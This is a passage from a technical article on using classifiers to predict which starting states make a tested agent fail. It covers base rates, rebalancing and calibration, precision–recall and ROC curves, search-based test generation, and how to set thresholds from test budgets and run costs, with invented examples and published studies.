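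The choice of cut-off can greatly change the base rate. Suppose the agent in the invented example fails nine times out of ten in 100 states, one time in ten in 1,100 others, and never in the rest. One run per state yields about 200 failures, as before. With ten runs per state, the majority rule gives about 100 failing states, while the rule that counts any failure gives about 816. The same agent therefore has a base rate of 0.1% under the first rule and 0.8% under the second, which also changes precision and recall.

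This cut-off is easy to confuse with the classifier's threshold, especially when both are 0.5. The tester applies the threshold to the scores to choose which states to run, then applies the cut-off to the outcomes of those runs to decide which states count as failures. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but lowering the cut-off can, because more states then count as failures and the classifier may score some of them low.

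Chance also makes the reruns harder to interpret. If the tester in this example reran every state with the same agent, about 108 of the 200 failures would become passes and about 108 passes would become failures. The humanoid's 439 and 406 are also nearly equal, so chance may explain most of them. Parking's 71 and 20 are far apart, which suggests that the agent improved. To separate chance from changes in the agent, a tester can run the final agent twice on the same states. Any labels that differ between those two runs differ by chance. If more labels differ between a run and the log, some of the logged labels are probably stale.

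Developers often don't need to repeat every run. If precision means the share of runs from flagged states that end in failure, running 1,000 flagged states once each estimates it at least as well as running 100 states ten times each. Repeats are worth doing when a developer needs to know whether one particular state fails reliably. Single runs are also enough for training, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the score equals the failure probability. A classifier can therefore learn failure frequencies from many states that the agent has visited only once.

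### What rebalancing does to the scores

With a base rate of 0.2%, about 60% of training batches of 256 states contain no failures. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes existing predictors of rare events as either too cautious or prone to missing the events. Testers therefore often rebalance the training data so that failures carry more weight.

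Yang and colleagues fill each batch with equal numbers of failures and passes. Biagiola and Tonella leave the data unchanged and multiply each example's loss by N/(2n), where N is the number of examples and n the number with the same label. In the invented example, a failure would get a weight of 250 and a pass about 0.5. Both methods make failures and passes count equally in training and inflate the scores.

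A short calculation corrects the inflation. The odds of failure in a given state are the product of two things: how much more often that state turns up among failures than among passes, and the overall odds of failure. Rebalancing leaves the first factor unchanged but sets the second to 1, when its true value is b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate. For a score s from such a classifier,

true odds = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b).

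The probability is then the odds divided by one plus the odds. At a base rate of 0.2%, the overall odds are 1 to 499, which gives these values:

| Score after rebalancing | True chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 1.8% |
| 0.96 | 4.6% |
| 0.99 | 17% |
| 0.998 | 50% |

A state with a score of 0.5 is exactly as risky as the average state. The tester has to set the threshold at about 0.963 to flag states with at least a 5% chance of failure, and small changes near that threshold matter a great deal. If failures make up a share m of the training data instead of half, the tester also multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/m.

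0.5 isn't a natural threshold, because its effect depends on how the classifier was trained. After rebalancing, it flags every state of above-average risk. Without rebalancing, a well-calibrated classifier scores above 0.5 only where failure is more likely than success, which may be almost nowhere. Yang and colleagues' classifiers, trained on balanced batches with labels from other agents, had precisions of 5.8%, 13.7% and 17.2% at a threshold of 0.5. When they retrained the pursuit-game classifier on fresh results, precision at that threshold rose from 5.8% to about 25% and recall fell from 56% to 24%. Yang and colleagues recommended 0.5 after trying several values, mainly because the classifier improved most with it during testing.

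The correction works only if the base rate is the final agent's failure rate on the pool the tester will screen. In the parking task, a score of 0.9 from a balanced classifier would mean a 19% chance of failure at the logged failure rate of 2.6%, but 11% at the rerun rate of 1.4%.

The formula also fails for some kinds of rebalancing. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested it on five datasets with two kinds of tree-based classifier. The formula corrected the scores after undersampling, which discards passes, but not after SMOTE, a common method that creates artificial failures by blending real ones. The artificial examples change which states look typical of failures, but the formula adjusts only for how common failures are.

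SMOTE damaged calibration only slightly in those tests, though. Undersampling damaged it much more, increasingly so as the imbalance grew. At 70 passes per failure, the main problem was that too few examples remained. The invented example has 499 passes per failure, so undersampling to equal numbers of passes and failures would leave only 400 of its 100,000 states.

Medical researchers have found the same inflation. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues in which logistic regression, after rebalancing, strongly overestimated the chance of the rarer outcome.

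### Checking and repairing calibration with few failures

A classifier is well calibrated if the agent fails in about 5% of the states with a score of 0.05, in 20% of those with a score of 0.2, and so on. The standard check is a reliability plot, for which the tester sorts freshly labelled states into bands by score and plots the share of failures in each band against the average score. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate scores that are too high.

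When failures are rare, bands of equal width work badly because nearly all the states fall into the lowest one. Dividing the top of the ranking finely and using logarithmic axes works better. Suppose the tester runs 100 random states from each of the four bands in the invented example and sees 40 failures above the strict threshold, 7 between strict and middle, 2 between middle and loose, and none below loose. The 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 50% for the top band and 3% to 14% for the second. In the lowest band the true rate is 0.02%, but 100 passes can't rule out a rate of 3%. The tester can therefore use the plot to check the scores where failures are fairly common, but learns almost nothing from it about the states at the bottom.

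Taking extra states from the top bands doesn't bias the plot if the tester picks at random within each band, because the failure rate at a given score stays the same. But the tester needs to weight the states when calculating recall or the overall failure rate from such a sample.

If the plot shows a bend or a shift, Platt scaling can often repair it. The method fits a line to the log odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = A × ln(s/(1 − s)) + B,

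where p is the corrected probability and s the original score. B moves all the scores up or down, and A stretches or compresses them. The correction for balanced training data is a special case in which A is 1 and B is ln(b/(1 − b)), or about −6.2 at a base rate of 0.2%.

When failures are scarce, the tester can use this special case, keeping A at 1 and choosing B so that the corrected probabilities of the labelled states add up to the number of failures among them. With 25 failures, the corrected probabilities are still uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Fitting A as well takes more failures, spread over a range of scores.

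Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of failure. It merges neighbouring groups of states wherever the higher-scoring group failed less often than the lower-scoring one. If the 50 highest-scoring states include 12 failures and the next 50 include 15, the method merges them and gives all 100 a failure probability of 27%.

The flexibility of isotonic regression is risky with few failures. If the three highest-scoring states all happen to fail, it may give them a failure probability of 100%. It also assigns the same probability to all states in a merged group, so a threshold can no longer separate them. For a tester with a few dozen failures, Platt scaling is usually safer.

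Many testers can skip calibration. A tester who will run the 50 highest-scoring states needs only the ranking, as does one who measures precision directly at several positions in the ranking and picks one of them. The base-rate correction and Platt scaling with a positive A both preserve the order of states, so neither can raise precision at a given recall.

Calibration matters when a tester uses scores as probabilities, as in the rule "run every state with at least a 5% chance of failure" or a forecast of how many failures the next 500 runs will find. It also matters when a tester merges lists from different classifiers, for example one for city roads and one for motorways. If a score of 0.9 means a 2% chance of failure in one list and a 20% chance in the other, the merged ranking will be wrong until both lists use the same scale.

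### Keeping the threshold off the training data

A classifier can memorise its training examples, so training failures tend to score higher than new failures of the same kind. If the threshold is set on those examples, the estimated precision and recall will be too high. Yang and colleagues warn against using training data even to estimate the precision used in their weights. They divide their labelled data 3:1:1 into training, validation and test parts, and measure the final results on another 200,000 states labelled with the tested agent.

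Each choice needs data that was not used for earlier choices, so the tester splits the data into four parts. The tester fits the classifier on the first part, chooses between versions of it on the second, calibrates it and sets the threshold on the third, and measures the reported precision and recall on the fourth. The first two parts can come from the log, but the last two should come from fresh runs of the final agent, because stale labels do the most harm in those parts.

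Skipping the fourth part makes the result look better than it is. Biagiola and Tonella compared 36 combinations of network depth and discarded log, trained each ten times, and chose among them by precision and recall on held-out data. They report the winners' precision on the same data, so it is probably somewhat too high. If 36 classifiers all had a true precision of 12% and the tester checked each on 100 different flagged states, the highest measured precision would be about 19% by chance.

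When failures are rare, a classifier's measured performance can depend heavily on how the data are split. Xu and colleagues used ten different splits, each with 20% of the states for testing and the same share of failures in every part. For parking, each test part held only about 13 current failures, so finding or missing one changed recall by almost eight percentage points. The classifier's average precision on that task had a standard deviation of 0.063 across the splits, about half its mean.

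A tester with few failures can use cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Every failure then helps set the threshold, but is scored by a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The five classifiers' scores may be on different scales, so the tester should calibrate each classifier or convert its scores to ranks before pooling them.

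Random splits can still leak information if the data contain near-copies. Two roads that differ by one degree in one bend, or two variants of the same maths problem, should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise the classifier is trained on one copy and can recognise the other in the test. For software agents, keeping all tasks from the same repository together is a sensible precaution when the tester wants to screen tasks from new repositories.

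## Measuring the precision–recall curve and what it fails to predict

A tester can measure precision and recall at every possible threshold on a held-out set of labelled states that were not used to train the classifier. Suppose the tester in the invented example collects this set by running the agent on a random tenth of the pool. The set contains 10,000 states, 20 of them failures, and took about three and a half days to collect at thirty seconds a run.

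### Drawing the curve

The tester sorts the held-out states from the highest score to the lowest and moves the threshold down the list one state at a time. At each step, the tester works out the precision so far and the recall out of the 20 failures. Each pair is a point on the precision–recall curve, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical one. The top of the list might look like this:

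| Rank | Outcome | Failures so far | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | Pass | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | Failure | 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 4 | Pass | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Pass | 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 6 | Failure | 3 | 50% | 15% |
| 7 | Pass | 3 | 43% | 15% |
| 8 | Failure | 4 | 50% | 20% |

The curve is jagged because each added state that passes lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, while each added failure raises both. The jumps are larger at the start of the curve, where the eighth state raises precision by seven percentage points, than around the 500th state, where one more failure raises it by only 0.2 points. The left end of the curve is therefore mostly noise, and a tester who sets the threshold at a high peak there is probably relying on a lucky run of states.

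The tester has to flag states with equal scores together, which leaves gaps between the points on the curve. A straight line across a gap overstates the precision. Halfway between the strict and middle thresholds, at 45% recall, a straight line gives a precision of 26%. But if the failures between the two thresholds are evenly spread, 90 of the 575 states flagged in the full pool would fail, a precision of 16%.

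### What the area under the curve measures

The usual summary of the curve is the area under it. One common way to compute this area, called average precision, averages the precision at each failure in the list. In the table those values are 100%, 67%, 50% and 50%, and the other 16 failures would add lower ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate. An area of 0.12 is therefore no better than random for an agent that fails 12% of the time, but very good for one that fails 0.2% of the time.

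If failures are evenly spread between thresholds, the invented classifier has an area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.19, roughly 96 times its baseline. Nearly two thirds of that area comes from the first 30% of recall, above the strict threshold. A tester who plans to use the loose threshold learns little from the area and should instead read the precision at 90% recall off the curve.

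The area under the precision–recall curve can rise while the ranking gets worse. Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on both ordinary and deliberately unusual states. Compared with ordinary poses, the area rose from 0.198 to 0.327 on the 5% of humanoid poses with the most abnormal torso height. But the AUROC, the chance that a random failure outscores a random pass, fell from 0.80 to 0.77. On the 20% of roads with the most curvature, the area rose from 0.422 to 0.475 and the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.75. The area probably rose because the agents fail more often in these harder states, which raises its baseline.

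### How a ROC curve can look good while precision is poor

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. At the loose threshold, the invented classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 4.8%, close to the ideal top-left corner of the plot. Its AUROC is about 0.94, but only 3.6% of the states flagged at that threshold fail.

Because the pool contains 99,800 passes, even thousands of wasted runs barely raise the false positive rate, though they lower precision. Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the base rate, so the same curve would give 95% precision at 90% recall in a pool where half the states fail.

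Most of the AUROC also comes from states that no tester would run. In the invented example, about 96% of the area lies to the right of the loose threshold, where the classifier ranks the 95,000 lowest-scoring states.

A second invented classifier shows how misleading this can be. It spreads all 200 failures evenly among its 10,000 highest-scoring states. Its AUROC is 0.95, slightly higher than the first classifier's. But its precision is 2% at every threshold down to the 10,000th state, so the first 150 runs would find about three failures, while the first classifier finds 60. The second classifier is better only for a tester who wants nearly every failure, because it reaches 95% recall after about 9,500 runs, compared with about 52,500 for the first.

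The two plots can disagree in this way only if the ROC curves cross. At a fixed recall, a lower false positive rate always means higher precision, so a classifier whose ROC curve is higher everywhere also has a higher precision–recall curve everywhere.

The curves of real classifiers do cross. On the parking task, Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.708 for a radial-basis network, a classical curve-fitting model, and 0.684 for Indago's classifier, but the network had the smaller area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.039 against 0.061. DreamTest's own AUROC was almost the same on all three tasks, between 0.80 and 0.83, while its precision–recall area ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. AUROC is still useful for checking whether a ranking has held up on a set with a different base rate, as with the unusual poses and roads, but a tester can't use it to predict how many runs will be wasted.

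### How little twenty failures can establish

At the middle threshold, the tester catches 12 of the 20 held-out failures, a recall of 60% with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If the true recall were 36%, the tester would catch 12 or more failures only 2.5% of the time; if it were 81%, the tester would catch 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Recall | 95% interval | States flagged | Precision | 95% interval |
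|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12–54% | 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| Middle | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36–81% | 100 | 12% | 6–20% |
| Loose | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% | 500 | 3.6% | 2–6% |

The recall intervals for the strict and middle thresholds overlap, although recall at the middle threshold must be at least as high. The 9,980 passes don't narrow these intervals, because recall depends only on failures. The tester would need about 92 failures to measure a recall of 60% to within ten points either way. At a base rate of 0.2%, finding that many would take about 46,000 random runs, nearly half the pool.

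The intervals in the table hold for thresholds chosen before the tester looks at the results. Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their failures, so one unlucky sample can push a long stretch of the curve down and still leave it looking smooth, which means smoothness isn't evidence of accuracy.

Comparing two classifiers on the same states is somewhat easier, because failures that both catch or both miss cancel out. Suppose a second classifier catches 15 of the 20 failures, including four that the first missed, and misses one that the first caught. Only those five failures distinguish the classifiers. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 37.5% of the time.

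Samples this small are fairly common in practice. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, van den Wildenberg (2025) chose among versions of a failure classifier for the parking agent by their AUROC on a validation set with 20 failures. With so few failures, an AUROC of 0.7 has a margin of error of about ±0.13. Van den Wildenberg trained the 15 best candidates ten times each, which guards against luck in training but not luck in the validation set, because every candidate was evaluated on the same 20 failures.

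### Correcting a set enriched with failures

Testers often enrich the held-out set with more failures than random runs would produce. Precision measured on this set is wrong until they weight the states to match the pool.

Suppose the tester keeps all 20 failures from a store of past results but only 200 of the 9,980 passes. Recall and the false positive rate are still right on average, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. But if the middle threshold flags 12 of the failures and two of the passes, precision appears to be 86%. Each kept pass represents about 50, so the two flagged passes should count as 100, and the corrected precision is 12 out of 112, or 11%. This is close to the true 12%, but it depends on only two flagged passes. One would have given an estimate of 19%, and three would have given 7%. Scoring takes almost no time, so a tester who has the other passes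 should keep them.

The tester can also enrich the set by running more high-scoring states. The failures then need weights too, as in importance sampling. If the tester runs 500 of the 1,000 states above the middle threshold and 500 of the 99,000 below it, each state run from above the threshold counts as two and each state run from below it counts as 198.

This gives a good estimate of precision above the threshold, but a very unstable one of recall. The tester can expect to see 60 failures above the threshold, which count as 120. Below it, the tester has a two-in-three chance of seeing none, in which case the estimated recall is 100%. If the tester sees one, it counts as 198 and the estimate falls to 38%. The true recall is 60%. The weights are correct, but the sample below the threshold contains too few failures to estimate recall reliably.

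### High figures from a setting where failure is common

Some published figures look far better than those in the invented example. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) studied agents that learn to walk to any chosen cell of a small grid, with a reward only on arrival. In the main setting, 20 agents each trained on an 8×8 grid. Dash ran every agent from every starting cell to every goal, and counted a goal as a failure if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starts.

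Dash's score comes from a fixed formula, not a trained classifier. It is the share of cells next to the goal from which the agent steps straight into it. Computing it takes at most four single moves from the agent, far less computation than a full set of runs. A low score suggests that the agent will fail, so the rule flags every goal that scores at or below the threshold.

| Threshold on the score | Precision | Recall |
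|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 17.1% |
| 0.25 | 98.6% | 32.0% |
| 0.33 | 98.8% | 61.1% |
| 0.50 | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| 0.67 | 83.9% | 97.3% |
| 0.75 | 80.0% | 99.4% |

Precision is perfect at the strictest threshold because the agent can only enter a goal from a neighbouring cell, so if it never steps in from any of them, it can't reach the goal. This would hold however rare failures were. Recall is low because most failing goals have at least one neighbour from which the agent does step in. In the table, precision rises slightly between 0.25 and 0.33 as the rule flags more goals.

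Dash recommends a threshold of 0.5, where precision and recall are both above 92%. But about 52% of the goals in this setting failed, so flagging every goal would have had a precision of 52%. The rule wrongly flagged about 8.6% of the goals that the agents could reach. With the same recall and false positive rate in the invented pool, it would flag about 8,800 states, of which 186 would fail, a precision of 2.1%. The invented classifier, at its loose threshold, finds 180 failures in 5,000 runs. Its precision of 3.6% is far below 92%, but it is the better of the two in that pool.

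Dash's larger grid also suggests that the base rate accounts for much of the rule's precision. On a 12×12 grid, where about 78% of goals failed, the same rule wrongly flagged about 21% of the reachable goals, yet its precision rose to 93.9%.

Even the 2.1% may be optimistic, because recall and the false positive rate would probably change too. A well-trained agent would step into most goals from every neighbouring cell, so many of its remaining failures would be loops far from the goal, which the score can't detect. Dash found such cases and proved that a perfect score near the goal doesn't guarantee success from further away.

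### Whether a better curve finds more failures

A precision–recall curve describes states whose outcomes the tester already knows. Its practical value depends on whether the classifier with the better curve also finds more failures in new tests. Xu and colleagues measured six classifiers on held-out states, then used each one to choose 50 new states to run and counted only failures that weren't already in the training log.

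They chose the 50 states in several ways. Ranking means scoring 3,000 random candidates and running the top 50. A genetic search starts with failures from the log, repeatedly combines and alters the highest-scoring states, and keeps the results that score higher still. It can score up to 5,000 states for each one it proposes. The table shows what single classifiers achieved on the humanoid:

| Classifier | Area under the precision–recall curve | New failures by ranking | New failures by genetic search |
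|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 0.198 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| Polynomial model | 0.177 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Radial-basis network | 0.167 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| Indago's classifier | 0.149 | 11.6 | 9.4 |
| Kriging, another curve-fitting method | 0.148 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| Indago's model of near-failures | 0.132 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

With ranking, the classifiers with larger areas generally found more failures. The rank correlation between area and new failures, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.8 for parking and about 0.9 for both the humanoid and driving. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The gains in area and in failures found were also roughly similar in size. On parking, DreamTest had about twice the area of Indago's classifier and found 4.6 new failures against 2.0. On driving, its area was 39% larger than the next best classifier's, and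 it found 22% more failures.

With genetic search, the same correlations fall to about 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. On the humanoid, genetic search found slightly more failures with the classifier that had the smallest area under the curve than with the one that had the largest. Six classifiers are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the humanoid counts for genetic search varied by two to five failures from run to run. But the correlation fell on all three tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

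The precision–recall curve is a reasonable guide when a tester samples states and runs the highest-scoring ones, but not when the tester searches for high-scoring states.

Biagiola and Tonella offer a sharper comparison, because they used the same classifier with different ways of choosing states. They had selected it for high precision, on the grounds that a search needs few false positives to guide it. The table compares its precision on held-out episodes with the number of failures in 100 generated states:

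| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on held-out episodes | 24% | 62% | 25% |
| Recall on held-out episodes | 17% | 48% | 12% |
| Failures in 100 random states | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failures in 100 states by best-of-n sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Failures in 100 states by hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Failures in 100 states by genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Hill climbing, Indago's step-by-step search, here always changes the feature that most affects the score. It found an average of nine failures, compared with six for sampling, which is the reported 50% gain. The two methods tied on parking, so the whole gain comes from the humanoid and driving. Genetic search found far more failures than either, but Biagiola and Tonella preferred hill climbing because its failures were more varied.

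On the driving task, the same classifier found anywhere from 5 to 42 failures, so its precision–recall curve can't explain the difference. Precision and recall also didn't predict which task would be easiest, because the humanoid classifier had by far the highest precision but found the fewest failures.

Some of that mismatch has causes other than search. The held-out episodes came from all but the first 5% of the training log, whereas the new tests used the final agent and, for the humanoid and driving, the stricter majority rule for failures. The simple sampling method found only one humanoid failure in 100, so the 62% precision was a bad forecast even without search.

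In two student projects at Delft, replacement classifiers also improved failure discovery without scoring significantly better on a standard classification metric. van den Wildenberg replaced Indago's classifier with an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences, and trained it on the car's path during each parking episode. Its precision on held-out episodes was 11.5%, against 24% for the original, but with genetic search, 34.6% of the states it led to were failures, against 30% for the original. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a separate thesis, tried a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Its AUROC was not significantly better than the original's, but it found 27.8% more failures over 50 experiments.

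These are bachelor's theses on a single simulated task, so they deserve less weight than the larger studies. The 24% in van den Wildenberg's comparison matches the figure Biagiola and Tonella published for their own test set. If it comes from there, the two precisions may have been measured on different states with different base rates. Still, finding more failures with a weaker classifier is consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues' genetic searches.

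### Why search breaks the link

Precision on held-out states is an average over states that the tester drew at random. A search instead creates new states and keeps moving towards higher classifier scores, so it ends up where the score is highest, whether or not the agent fails there.

Suppose the hypothetical classifier gives its highest score to one harmless state in 100,000. In the pool, this adds a single false positive at the strict threshold and lowers precision from 40% to 39.7%. No held-out set of realistic size would reveal this change. But a search that maximizes the score and can reach such states will keep selecting them, and the agent will pass every run, so the search's precision will be zero. If the highest scores are instead in a region where the agent does fail, almost every run will fail and precision will be close to 100%, even though the held-out curve is practically the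 same.

The more states a search scores, the more likely it is to find such an error. Choosing the top 50 from 3,000 random candidates also favours states that the classifier overrates, but only among the states drawn. A genetic search scores thousands of states for each proposal, refining each from the last, so it has far more chances to find one that the classifier overrates.

Averaging several separately trained classifiers can reduce the problem, since they are unlikely to overrate the same states. Xu and colleagues did this with ten copies of each model. For Indago's classifier on parking, averaging raised the number of new failures from 2.0 to 2.7 with ranking, but from 5.4 to 11.2 with genetic search. The larger gain with genetic search is what one would expect if the search had been exploiting errors peculiar to a single copy. Ranking sometimes gained a lot too, as on the humanoid,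 where averaging raised DreamTest's number of new failures from 12.7 to 21.5. The polynomial model is identical each time it is trained on the same data, so its copies had few separate errors to cancel, and with ranking it gained nothing on parking or driving.

An accurate classifier can also hinder a search by leading it back to known failures. On the driving task, ten averaged copies of DreamTest guided a genetic search to 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of those were exact repeats of failures in the log. Only 3.8 were new, compared with 12.2 when the same classifier ranked random roads. Xu and colleagues suggest one plausible explanation, which they did not test separately. The classifier may have marked out the failing region around each starting road so precisely that the search never left it, whereas the noisier scores of a less accurate classifier may push the search elsewhere.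 Because a search that starts from known failures can return repeats, raw failure counts can make it look more effective than it is, including the 42 in 100 that Biagiola and Tonella found on driving.

Biagiola and Tonella argue that a search doesn't need perfect scores, only a reliable direction in which to move. This is persuasive, but it weakens their case for choosing the classifier by precision. To guide a search, the score must rise along the way from an ordinary state to a failing one. Precision at a single threshold measures the fraction of random states scoring above it that fail, not whether the score rises along the way.

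A tester who plans to search should therefore measure precision on states that the search itself produces. A pilot of 50 runs gives a rough estimate. If 10 of the 50 fail, the 95% interval for precision runs from 10% to 34%. The tester should discard repeats of known failures before counting, and should run a new pilot after changing either the classifier or the search method. Recall can't be measured this way, because a search can keep creating new states, which leaves no fixed total of failures to divide by. Recall on the held-out set applies only to states drawn in the same way as that set.

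## Setting the threshold by test budget and cost

After measuring a precision–recall curve, a tester still has to choose a point on it. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, that number largely determines the choice. Otherwise, the tester has to weigh the cost of a run against the value of finding a failure.

### Filling the budget from the top of the ranking

Under the budget rule, the tester sorts all the states by score and runs as many as the budget allows, starting with the highest. The threshold is the score of the last state run. Like best-of-n selection, the rule doesn't require calibrated scores.

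Suppose the tester in the invented example can afford 500 runs. Choosing a threshold first and then sampling from the flagged states finds far fewer failures than working down the ranking:

| How the tester spends 500 runs | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| Random states from the whole pool | 1 |
| Random states from the 5,000 above the loose threshold | 18 |
| Random states from the 1,000 above the middle threshold | 60 |
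| All 150 above the strict threshold, then 350 of the next 850 | 85 |

The loose threshold flags 180 failures, but the tester can run only a tenth of the flagged states and so finds a tenth of those failures. The strict threshold flags so few states that testing only those would leave 350 runs unused.

A budget of B runs can't find more than B failures, so recall can't exceed B divided by the number of failures in the pool, however good the ranking. With 200 failures, 50 runs can reach a recall of at most 25%, while 500 runs could in principle find all of them. Real rankings fall well short of this limit. If failures are evenly spread above the strict threshold, the invented classifier's top 50 states contain about 20 failures, a recall of 10%. Its top 500 contain 85, a recall of 42%. Reaching 90% recall with this classifier takes 5,000 runs, so a tester with a budget of 500 can't reach it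 at any threshold.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, applied a budget of this kind to 44 image classifiers. They wanted to predict which images a classifier would get wrong after the images were shown on a screen or printed, and then photographed. They ranked the images by the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label after software had corrupted the image. Under mild conditions, testing the riskiest 20% found 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those in print, where random choice would have found 20%. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36% with the same number of tests. Image classifiers are not agents, but these results show how much a better ranking can add with the same budget.

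If the budget is in hours and the runs differ in length, the tester should rank states by failure probability divided by expected running time. A state with a 6% chance of failure and a 30-second run yields 7.2 failures per hour, while one with an 8% chance and a 60-second run yields 4.8.

### SDC-Scissor and the value of a fixed budget

An early study, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022), shows how much a fairly weak classifier can improve the use of a test budget. Its tool, SDC-Scissor, uses simple features of the road, such as its length and the number and radius of its turns, to predict whether a simulated car will leave its lane. Logistic regression was the best classifier overall.

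In one experiment, the tool drew roads at random from a pool and kept those that the classifier flagged until it had filled a small test suite. Birchler and colleagues repeated this 30 times with pools in which different shares of the roads led to failure. The totals for the two most extreme pools were:

| | Pool with about 5% failures | Pool with about 70% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged roads that failed | 40 of 300 | 263 of 300 |
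| Precision | 13% | 88% |
| Recall | 80% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 31% |
| Extra failures compared with random choice | 133% | 30% |

Recall and the false positive rate hardly differ between the pools, so the gap in precision comes almost entirely from the base rate. The classifier was more useful in the pool where its precision was lower, because when 70% of the roads fail, even a perfect classifier can find only 43% more failures than random choice.

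This procedure also samples from the flagged roads instead of running them in order of predicted failure probability. The logistic regression gives every road such a probability, so running the highest-ranked roads would probably have found more failures in the same number of runs.

SDC-Scissor also saved more time when failures were rarer. To find ten failures in the 5% pool, it needed about 99 runs and 84 minutes, compared with 171 runs and 141 minutes for random choice. In the 70% pool, it needed 11 runs instead of 14 and saved about two and a half minutes. A passing road took about 53 seconds to run and a failing one about 38, probably because the simulation ends when the car leaves its lane. A false positive therefore used more of the test budget than a true positive.

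In another experiment, each method had six hours and a generator that kept producing new roads. Random testing ran 472 roads and found 195 failures. With a classifier trained in advance, SDC-Scissor ran 405 roads and found 265 failures, which cut the number of runs without a failure from 277 to 140. The classifier's precision was 65% and its recall was 82%. Birchler and colleagues also tried a classifier that started with only 60 labelled roads and retrained as results came in. Its recall was 59%, but its precision was 68% and it found 256 failures. The failures it missed mattered little because the generator could quickly supply other roads.

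The classifier trained in advance had also used results from thousands of earlier runs. A team should count the resources those runs require when deciding whether to train a classifier. Once the runs are done, the resources they used are irrelevant to where the team sets the threshold.

### Comparing the cost of a run with the value of a failure

A budget may be larger or smaller than it should be. To check, the tester can estimate whether each further run is worth its cost. Let c be the cost of one run, v the value of finding a failure, and p the probability that the agent fails in a given state. Running the state gains pv on average and costs c, so it is worthwhile if

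p > c / v.

This is a simple case of cost-sensitive classification, whose general rule Elkan set out in 2001. The threshold is the same whether each missed failure counts as a loss of v or each found failure counts as a gain of v. The rule requires true probabilities, so a tester whose classifier was trained on rebalanced data has to correct the scores first or measure the failure rate in each part of the ranking.

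In the invented example, each step down the ranking has its own failure rate, the marginal precision:

| Part of the ranking | Runs | Failures | Marginal precision | Runs per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above strict | 150 | 60 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Strict to middle | 850 | 60 | 7.1% | 14 |
| Middle to loose | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% | 67 |
| Below loose | 95,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 4,750 |

If a failure is worth 20 runs, c/v is 5%, and the tester should stop at the middle threshold. If it is worth 100 runs, c/v is 1%, and the tester should go on to the loose one. A rough estimate of a failure's worth is enough, because any estimate between 15 and 66 runs leads to the middle threshold.

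For language-model agents, these values can be small sums. Asgari and colleagues priced the run of 500 software tasks at $225, or 45 cents per task. At that price, a failure worth 100 runs is worth $45, which may be less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. A tester whose runs are this cheap can justify a low threshold if checking the results takes little human effort. If a person has to review every run, c should include the cost of that time.

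Using overall precision instead of marginal precision can lead to a threshold that is too low. Suppose a failure is worth 50 runs, so c/v is 2%. Overall precision at the loose threshold is 3.6%, which is above 2%, but the last 4,000 runs find failures at a rate of only 1.5%. Stopping at the middle threshold finds 120 failures, worth 6,000 runs, and uses 1,000 runs, for a net gain of 5,000. Going on to the loose threshold finds 180 failures, worth 9,000 runs, and uses 5,000 runs, for a net gain of 4,000. Because the total is still a net gain, the loss of 1,000 on the last 4,000 runs is easy to miss.

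Marginal precision is harder to measure than overall precision because each part of the ranking contains fewer failures. In the held-out set with 20 failures, the tester would see about six failures among the 85 states between the strict and middle thresholds, a rate of about 7%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 3% to 15%, which includes the 5% cutoff for a failure worth 20 runs, so the tester can't be confident from this set that those states are worth running.

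The tester can get better evidence by running states in batches, from the highest classifier score down, and tracking the failure rate in the most recent batches. A single poor batch isn't enough reason to stop, because if the true failure rate is 7.1%, a batch of 100 has about a 15% chance of containing fewer than five failures.

To combine the budget and cost rules, the tester runs states in order until either the budget runs out or marginal precision falls below c/v. If each failure is worth 20 runs, a budget of 500 runs will run out while another run would still be worthwhile, which is a sound argument for a larger budget. With a budget of 5,000 runs, the tester should stop after about 1,000 and save the rest.

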